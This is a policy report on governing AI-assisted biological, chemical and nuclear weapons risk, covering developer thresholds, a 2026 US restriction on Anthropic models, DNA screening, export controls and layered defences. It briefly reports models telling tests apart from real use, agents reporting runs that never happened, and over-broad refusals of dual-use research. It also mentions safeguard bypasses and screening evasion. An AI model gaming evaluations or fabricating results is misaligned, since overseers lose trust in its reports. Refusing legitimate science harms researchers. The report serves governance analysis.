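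Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that Anthropic limited some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. When the evidence is uncertain, a limit may be fairer than a ban because a wrongly suspected scientist can keep working, but it also leaves a real attacker with some help.

Vetting could cover the project as well as the person. The Frontier Model Forum suggests additional authorization and human review for higher-risk biological work. Unlike the approval checkpoints in MADA, a checkpoint meant to prevent misuse needs an approver who is independent of the user. The best time for this approval is probably when the user sets or changes the objective. That happens only a few times in most projects, so the delay would be small.

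### Developers' thresholds

Developers apply their strictest controls only to some models. Many have published frameworks that name dangerous abilities, explain how to test for them and commit the company to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

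A threshold works only if the test reveals what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. The developer also usually sets the threshold and decides whether its own model has crossed it, while under pressure from competitors to release quickly.

A model that is fairly harmless alone may be much more capable in a research loop that gives it a good simulator or biological tool. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to test models and tools together. However, no developer can test every combination, because customers connect their own tools after release.

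### US limits on model release in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government went from asking for early access to new models to blocking two of them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces most of the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for voluntary testing of advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
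| 12 June | An export control directive bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both models from all users |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again |

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that nothing in that part of it authorizes a mandatory licence. It covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, as measured by a classified test, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. About a week later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests that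 would also cover biological weapons and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The directive of 12 June gave no details of the government's concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understood that officials had learned of a way around some of the model's safeguards. It argues that the demonstration it saw revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It concedes that perfect protection is probably impossible today and that someone will likely find a general way around its safeguards. It relies on several layers of defence meant to make such methods narrow or expensive and to detect their use quickly.

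The legal basis was contested. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the directive required a licence for the models themselves, although the government had rescinded the export category for model weights in May 2025. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commerce Department partly relented, allowing listed organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the supposedly voluntary framework had become licensing in practice. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials finalized the framework in August but still hadn't published it in September.

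A ban based on nationality is a poorly targeted control on weapons work. It would have let an American with harmful intentions keep using the models while excluding Anthropic's own foreign staff. Chatham House points out that limits on foreign access can also exclude other countries' AI safety institutes, which help find weaknesses in safeguards. The June measures did show that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn very quickly, which could be valuable if someone discovered a serious danger after release.

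Chatham House reports that the government directed agencies on 5 June to end contracts with AI companies that limit how it uses their tools. Such limits were one of the few ways a supplier could restrict a state weapons laboratory.

### What the controls cost scientists

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are blocked most often. If 1 percent of exchanges concern sensitive biology and all the blocks fall on those, an overall rate of 0.05 percent means that biologists have one in 20 of these exchanges blocked. Anthropic says that Fable 5 restricts "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries", and many users have complained that its safeguards are too broad. Chemists can have the same problem, and Noever and McKee began their study partly because a model would not discuss chemical methods for recycling plastic. In June, every laboratory that had built a research loop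 on Fable 5 lost access to the model with almost no notice.

These costs can still be worth paying. If the company in the million-project example stops every flagged project, and each wrongly stopped one loses $50,000, the 1,000 false alarms cost $50 million, or a little over $5 million for each malicious project stopped. If a successful attack would cause $1 billion of harm, the policy is worth its cost as long as each malicious project had more than about a 0.5 percent chance of success.

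The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of success. But they show why a developer might reasonably tolerate 99 percent false alarms in a field where one success could be catastrophic, and why the same strictness would make no sense for fan blades. Human review would further reduce the harm from false alarms, because most of the innocent projects could continue.

### Models that anyone can download

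Most of these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run the model on their own computers. They don't have to install the developer's classifiers, and the developer can't see their tool calls or check who they are. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can modify or retrain such models in ways that bypass their safeguards. Data filtering is harder to undo, and a developer can still decide not to release a model that crosses a threshold. After releasing the weights, however, the developer can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

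Downloadable models can already run useful research loops. The Argonne team used one to screen materials on a supercomputer, and in RAND's test, downloadable models handled a harmless biological tool about as well as closed ones.

Scientists have good reasons to want models they can download. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and a research group can repeat an experiment years later with exactly the same model. A downloaded model would also have kept working through the June shutdown.

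Strict controls on closed models can delay misuse while those models are more capable than the ones anyone can download. If downloadable models reach a dangerous level of ability a year after closed ones, effective controls delay misuse by about a year, which governments could use to prepare vaccines or tighten checks on materials. Once an equally capable model is free to download, strict controls on closed models mainly inconvenience honest users, and anyone who wants to restrict a loop has to control something else it needs, such as the simulator, the data, the computer or the laboratory.

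## Controls on codes, data, computers and laboratories

Someone who has downloaded a language model still needs a simulator, data and computers to run a research loop, and materials and a laboratory to build anything. Governments and suppliers can check the users of each of these even if they have no control over the model. The table shows how binding the main controls were in the United States in late 2026.

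| What the control covers | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators and technical data | Export licences | Law in force |
| Nuclear weapons information | Classification as Restricted Data | Law in force, but untested for information an AI derives |
| Biological tools and datasets | Managed access and data tiers | Voluntary practice in places, wider use proposed |
| Rented computers | Identity checks on customers | Proposal |
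| Synthetic DNA for federally funded research | Screening of orders and customers | Binding policy, phased in until October 2027 |
| Other synthetic DNA | Screening of orders and customers | Voluntary practice, with bills in Congress |
| Remote laboratories | Customer checks and human authorization | Mostly voluntary, common rules proposed |
| Listed pathogens and toxins | Registration and staff checks | Law in force |
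| Purely computational research | Review by the institution | Voluntary practice |
| Unclassified publications | Review for possible misuse | Voluntary practice |
| The Genesis Mission platform | Vetting and security rules | Presidential order in force |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Treaty bans | Law in force |

### Export control of simulators

An *export control* requires a government licence before someone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The US Commerce Department controls items with both civilian and military uses, the State Department controls military items, and the Energy Department controls assistance to foreign nuclear programmes. A simulator can fall under any of the three, depending on what it computes. If a company in the United States gives a foreign employee controlled source code, US law also treats this as an export to the employee's own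 country.

A licence system can still allow civilian use. Reactor engineers and hospital physicists in many countries use MCNP, a Los Alamos program that calculates how radiation travels through matter. They apply to a distribution centre at Oak Ridge, which checks the applicants and licenses them individually.

US controls generally exempt software and research that anyone can freely obtain. URSA's code is public, so a foreign laboratory can use the agents without a licence and needs permission only for a controlled simulator. Remote use is harder to classify. Commerce Department guidance has traditionally treated running a program on someone else's computer as a service, not as an export of the program, although the results may need their own licence. An agent that sends tool calls to a remote simulator receives those results without holding a copy of the code.

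A surrogate model that fits on a laptop can replace a simulator for the designs that the model, a trained network, has learned about. If the simulator needs a licence, officials also have to decide whether the surrogate needs one, since it may contain most of what a designer wanted from the simulator.

The law can also require a licence for an ordinary program that is not on any control list if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In principle this could cover a general-purpose optimizer, but the supplier rarely learns the buyer's objective.

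### Nuclear secrets that an AI works out for itself

Measurements of how atomic nuclei react are mostly public, because reactor designers and hospitals depend on them. Governments keep weapons test results secret, along with the computer programs that rely on them. A surrogate model trained on classified simulations would normally be classified too, because it can reproduce their results.

Most US secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it exists, even if its author never saw a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It belongs to a category called *Restricted Data*, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material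 to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has removed from the category, which includes most of what civilian reactor engineers need.

Courts have barely tested the US government's power to restrict nuclear information produced privately. In 1979, the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had written from public sources and interviews. A judge issued a temporary ban, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. No higher court decided whether the ban was compatible with freedom of speech. In 2001, the Energy Department classified parts of a uranium enrichment method that a private Australian company had developed.

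The definition doesn't require a human author. Read literally, it would make a weapon design Restricted Data as soon as an AI agent derived it from open papers and a simulator. That reading leaves several questions open:

- An AI's design may be wrong, and it is unclear whether the law covers a design that wouldn't work.
- People without a security clearance can't compare the output with the government's classification guides, because many of those guides are secret too.
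- The criminal penalties for passing on Restricted Data depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe. A user who didn't understand the output might have neither the intent nor the knowledge.
- An AI company that stores its customers' conversations could hold Restricted Data without knowing it.

The law probably affects US companies and universities most, which have reason to avoid the subject altogether. It does not constrain a foreign government that runs its own research loop.

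### Managed access to biological tools and data

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, points out in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that researchers normally share biological data freely because they collect it for discovery and medicine, not for warfare. She worries more about open tools and datasets than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access for commercial reasons.

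Only some AI biological tools would need tighter control. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 advanced tools. It placed 13 in a "red" group of high concern, 15 in an "amber" group that needs case-by-case assessment, and the other 29, about half, in neither. RAND plans to keep the ratings up to date on a public website but show the detailed assessments only to trusted government users, because a full list of the most dangerous tools could help someone choose one.

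The Frontier Model Forum judges that safeguards built into individual tools are not enough on their own, so it recommends combining them with controls on the model, the agent and the computers they run on.

Managed access already works for human genome data, an example Guerra gives in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). The US National Institutes of Health publishes many summary results openly, but scientists who want individual people's records must apply to a committee. The original aim was to protect privacy. A scheme to prevent misuse could grade datasets in the same way:

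| Tier | Who gets access | How they use the data |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Free download |
| Registered | Anyone with a verified identity | Download under agreed terms |
| Approved | People whose employer and project a committee has checked | Download to a secure computer |
| Enclosed | A smaller approved group | Analysis on the owner's computer, with only the results leaving |

This table is illustrative, not an official standard. The enclosed tier suits research loops particularly well, because an agent would have to send its tool calls to the data owner's computer. The owner could then record the whole sequence of calls, including those from a downloaded model that no AI company can monitor.

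Tiers are most useful for new datasets, because nobody can recall data that thousands of people have already copied. Restricting a tool may achieve less than restricting the data behind it. SecureBio found that a recent model could rebuild published biological tools from the papers describing them. This suggests that an agent may be able to replace a missing program, but it can't replace measurements that nobody has released.

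National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes two bills in Congress, one of which would make the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for protecting genetic data systems. This would help against theft, but not against deliberate misuse by an approved user.

### Whether checks on computing could help

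In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train very large AI models. Such checks can find customers who use enormous computing power, but many surrogate models need very little.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, shows the difference in scale. It required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Suppose a graphics processor performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. One full training session for the shock-physics surrogate by Jekel and colleagues, at 1,920 processor-hours, then comes to

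1,920 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ operations

This is more than 100 times below the lower threshold. The fusion surrogate by Shachar and colleagues took four processor-hours, almost 70,000 times below it. Even with processors ten times as fast, neither would come close to the threshold. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, makes a similar point about biology, where a relatively small model trained on detailed data can design working viruses that infect bacteria. A lower threshold would catch more of these projects, but also a vast number of ordinary ones.

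Customer checks are more promising before training, when a project has to run thousands of full simulations to produce training data. A group without a supercomputer would probably have to rent one. The cloud company would see the account, the payment and the processor-hours used, but not necessarily the purpose of the work. Public supercomputing centres ask for more information. Oak Ridge, for example, requires users of its open machines to describe their projects, and forbids using the machines to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Cloud companies could require a similar description for the largest simulation jobs.

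These checks could therefore slow a group that has to generate its own training data on rented machines, but they would do little against a state with its own supercomputer or someone who already has a finished surrogate.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence as text. Before making the DNA, a careful supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use. Ordering DNA is one of the few points in developing a biological weapon where a digital design has to pass through a business before it becomes physical.

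Much of the DNA supply industry screens orders voluntarily, through a consortium with a common procedure. Jason Gammack, a DNA supplier, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the sale.

The US government tied screening to research funding in 2024, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, but a presidential order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter that asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. On 5 November, the White House issued the replacement. NTI's *New U.S.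 DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
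- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening software and the suppliers.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

This is much stronger than asking suppliers to vouch for themselves. But the policy depends on federal money, so it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms from US experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and only the United States, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague.

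Congress could close the domestic gap. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis companies, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and make the law cover every supplier that sells to US or foreign customers. California is considering its own law.

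The gap in foreign screening is harder to close. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes adding screening to the agenda of US–China talks on AI. It argues that the two countries could agree on screening relatively easily because it places little burden on AI developers and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US rules without a treaty in order to sell in the large US market.

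The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has proposed targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list them: more than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough illustration, suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. If a buyer picks a supplier at random, the chance of stopping the order is

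0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

The chance is far lower if buyers can find out which suppliers don't screen. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want public information to leave buyers unsure which suppliers those are, and want legitimate buyers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

Screening software also needs regular updates. An October 2025 study in *Science* reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software in computer tests (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. The Frontier Model Forum says the upgraded tools detect some such sequences, so others may still get through.

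### Records of how an AI made a design

A supplier that receives an unfamiliar sequence can't easily tell what its designer was trying to achieve. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose attaching a record of the design process that nobody can alter unnoticed. One of the methods they use, *hash chaining*, gives each entry a short code that depends on the entry and on the code before it:

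hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry (such as a change of objective), hᵢ is its code, and H is a standard function that turns any text into a short string. Changing an entry changes its code and every later code, so the codes no longer match a copy kept elsewhere. A special chip can also sign the record to show which machine produced it.

For a research loop, such a record could show that a search rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. It can't prove that the user described the project honestly, and it doesn't cover work done outside the logged tools. If suppliers treated a missing record as suspicious, laboratories with old or home-made software would have to explain themselves more often.

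Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature and the institutions harder to establish. Someone has to run the shared system and have enough trained staff to review the records. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) lists seven priorities, including checks of design records before DNA synthesis and better enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment. Better enforcement could start sooner, because the rules already exist.

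### Remote laboratories and hazardous experiments

A remote laboratory can carry out an experiment for someone who has never been in a laboratory. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a customer who designs an experiment on a laptop in one country and has robots perform it in another. They mention a proposal for laboratories to verify their customers and form a security consortium like the one for gene synthesis companies. Checks on remote experiments are still largely voluntary.

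If an order is unclear, a laboratory would need to check the customer and also find out which samples the customer is sending, what the robots will make and whether the product will leave the building. Laboratory staff have an advantage over an AI company because they can inspect the physical ingredients.

King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Human authorization would break that connection, but a person can't approve every step of a project like GPT-5's protein work at Ginkgo, which involved tens of thousands of mixtures. A biosafety officer could instead approve a list of ingredients, amounts and procedures once, and a program could block anything outside it. Ginkgo already used a similar program to check that each plate was valid. The loop would need new approval only to go beyond the list, so the delay would be small for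 most projects.

US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must already register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who work with these materials. These rules apply whether a person or an AI agent planned the experiment.

### Review and publication

Universities with federal funding have committees that review many experiments with organisms or altered DNA. A simulation uses neither, so it may never reach a committee. The 2024 US policy on dual-use biology only encouraged institutions to review computational work that could produce dangerous designs, and the May 2025 order called for replacing that policy too. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* that dual-use research policies be updated for the risks from AI, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

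Reviewing every simulation would overwhelm the committees and achieve very little. A short questionnaire about each project's objective and design space could exempt almost all of them from review. A search for quieter fans would be exempt, while a search that scored molecules by their toxicity would be reviewed, even if it was meant to find safer medicines.

Once the research is finished, the team has to decide what to publish. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave unclassified basic research as unrestricted as possible and to use classification where national security requires control. Staff with access to secrets need approval to publish their papers, but other scientists mostly decide for themselves. Many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose findings that someone could misuse, so RAND has drafted a framework for making that decision.

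A research loop's owners can separately release the paper, the agents' code, the surrogate model, the training data and the list of designs. They can publish their general conclusion and withhold the designs, much as the scientists who reversed a drug search did. Others then can't fully check the result, which is a serious drawback in a field where agents sometimes report runs that never happened.

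The Genesis Mission order sets stricter terms for its own platform. The Energy Department must follow federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. Outside partners must also comply with export controls and privacy law, and pass strict vetting, before they can use the datasets, models and computers.

### How the treaties define a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection, and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. The treaties therefore cover newly invented chemicals and organisms even if an AI designed them and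 no official list includes them.

Both treaties are in force and ban development as well as possession. They bind governments, which must prohibit such work by people under their authority. In the United States, developing a chemical or biological weapon is a crime.

Neither treaty specifies when a computer search becomes development. The drug company's team ran its reversed search to warn a conference about misuse, and the treaties allow work for protective purposes. Another team that ran the same program to choose a weapon to build could be taking the first step in a banned programme, even though its files might look identical to the drug company's.

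According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, norms such as the Biological Weapons Convention predate current AI and are poorly suited to its challenges. The convention's enforcement is less suited to them than its definition of a prohibited weapon, which still works because it depends on purpose rather than technology. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit factories and measure stocks, but the biological convention has no inspectors, and neither treaty has a routine way to examine a simulation. Nuclear inspections in countries without nuclear weapons have a firmer basis because they mainly track uranium and plutonium, which are easier to measure than intentions.

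### RAND's layered strategy

No control in this section would stop every kind of misuse, so in August RAND (2026) proposed a strategy that combines nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one expands the screening of products and customers, two detect misuse and share warning signs, and three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing of attackers and rapid response to outbreaks. The strategy is meant for extreme cases, and RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) explains that the team considered events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

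An individual with few resources may fail for lack of information or materials, but a state can get both. The strategy for states is therefore to persuade them that an attack would bring little benefit or that others would identify the attacker. The calculation below uses invented figures for the chance that each layer stops a project.

| Layer | Lone individual | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on information and tools | 50% | 5% |
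| Screening of materials | 60% | 5% |
| Detection | 40% | 20% |
| Deterrence | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of getting past all four | 10% | 29% |

The last row is the product of the chances of getting past each layer, assuming the layers work independently. Without screening, the individual's chance rises from 10 to 24 percent, while the state's barely changes. Without deterrence, the state's chance rises from 29 to 72 percent. Real layers aren't independent, because a respected scientist might pass the checks of a model developer, a data owner and a DNA supplier for the same reason.

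Layers can also strengthen one another when the companies that run them share information. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* notes that signs which look ambiguous to each company may form a clear pattern when combined. Suppose the odds that a project is malicious are 1 to 100,000, and an AI company, a DNA supplier and a remote laboratory each notice something ten times as common in malicious projects as in others. Each company alone would put the odds at 1 to 10,000. If the three signs are independent, combining them raises the odds to 1 to 100, which would justify a closer look.

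Sharing such signs would need a common system that no single company can run, and it would expose customers' unpublished work to more people. RAND also cautions that some measures will take years to build and that several will be much less effective if the United States acts alone. Researchers have not quantified how much the nine measures would reduce the risk, and they have few chances to do so because such events are rare.

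### Cost, openness and unequal access

The most immediate burden falls on the organizations that do the checking. NIST has to set up the new DNA rules within 340 days, and 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford is unsure whether the money will arrive. Esvelt expects biosafety officers to have much more work. Because one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, cautious universities may add rules of their own.

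Tiered access to data can also slow science. Open biological databases let anyone test a new idea or check a published claim, and a committee that takes two months to approve each request would make both harder. The delay would slow a research loop that could run a hundred analyses in a day even more than it would slow a person. Guerra proposes restricting only the datasets most relevant to misuse and paying for large new ones that help cure diseases. This would protect most research, although scientists who work on dangerous pathogens, including those who develop vaccines, would still face most of the checks.

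As with vetting for AI models, small companies and independent scientists would find these checks harder to pass than large universities would. Berke and colleagues consider the uneven burden of audit records a more serious obstacle than the technology. Export controls also depend on nationality, so two equally qualified members of the same team may have different rights to use a simulator.

Laboratories in poorer countries may find even a fair system too expensive. The Hindustan Times article argues that India could maintain screening software for them as an affordable service, as it has done with digital identity and payments. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks and wouldn't require scientists to ask for permission.
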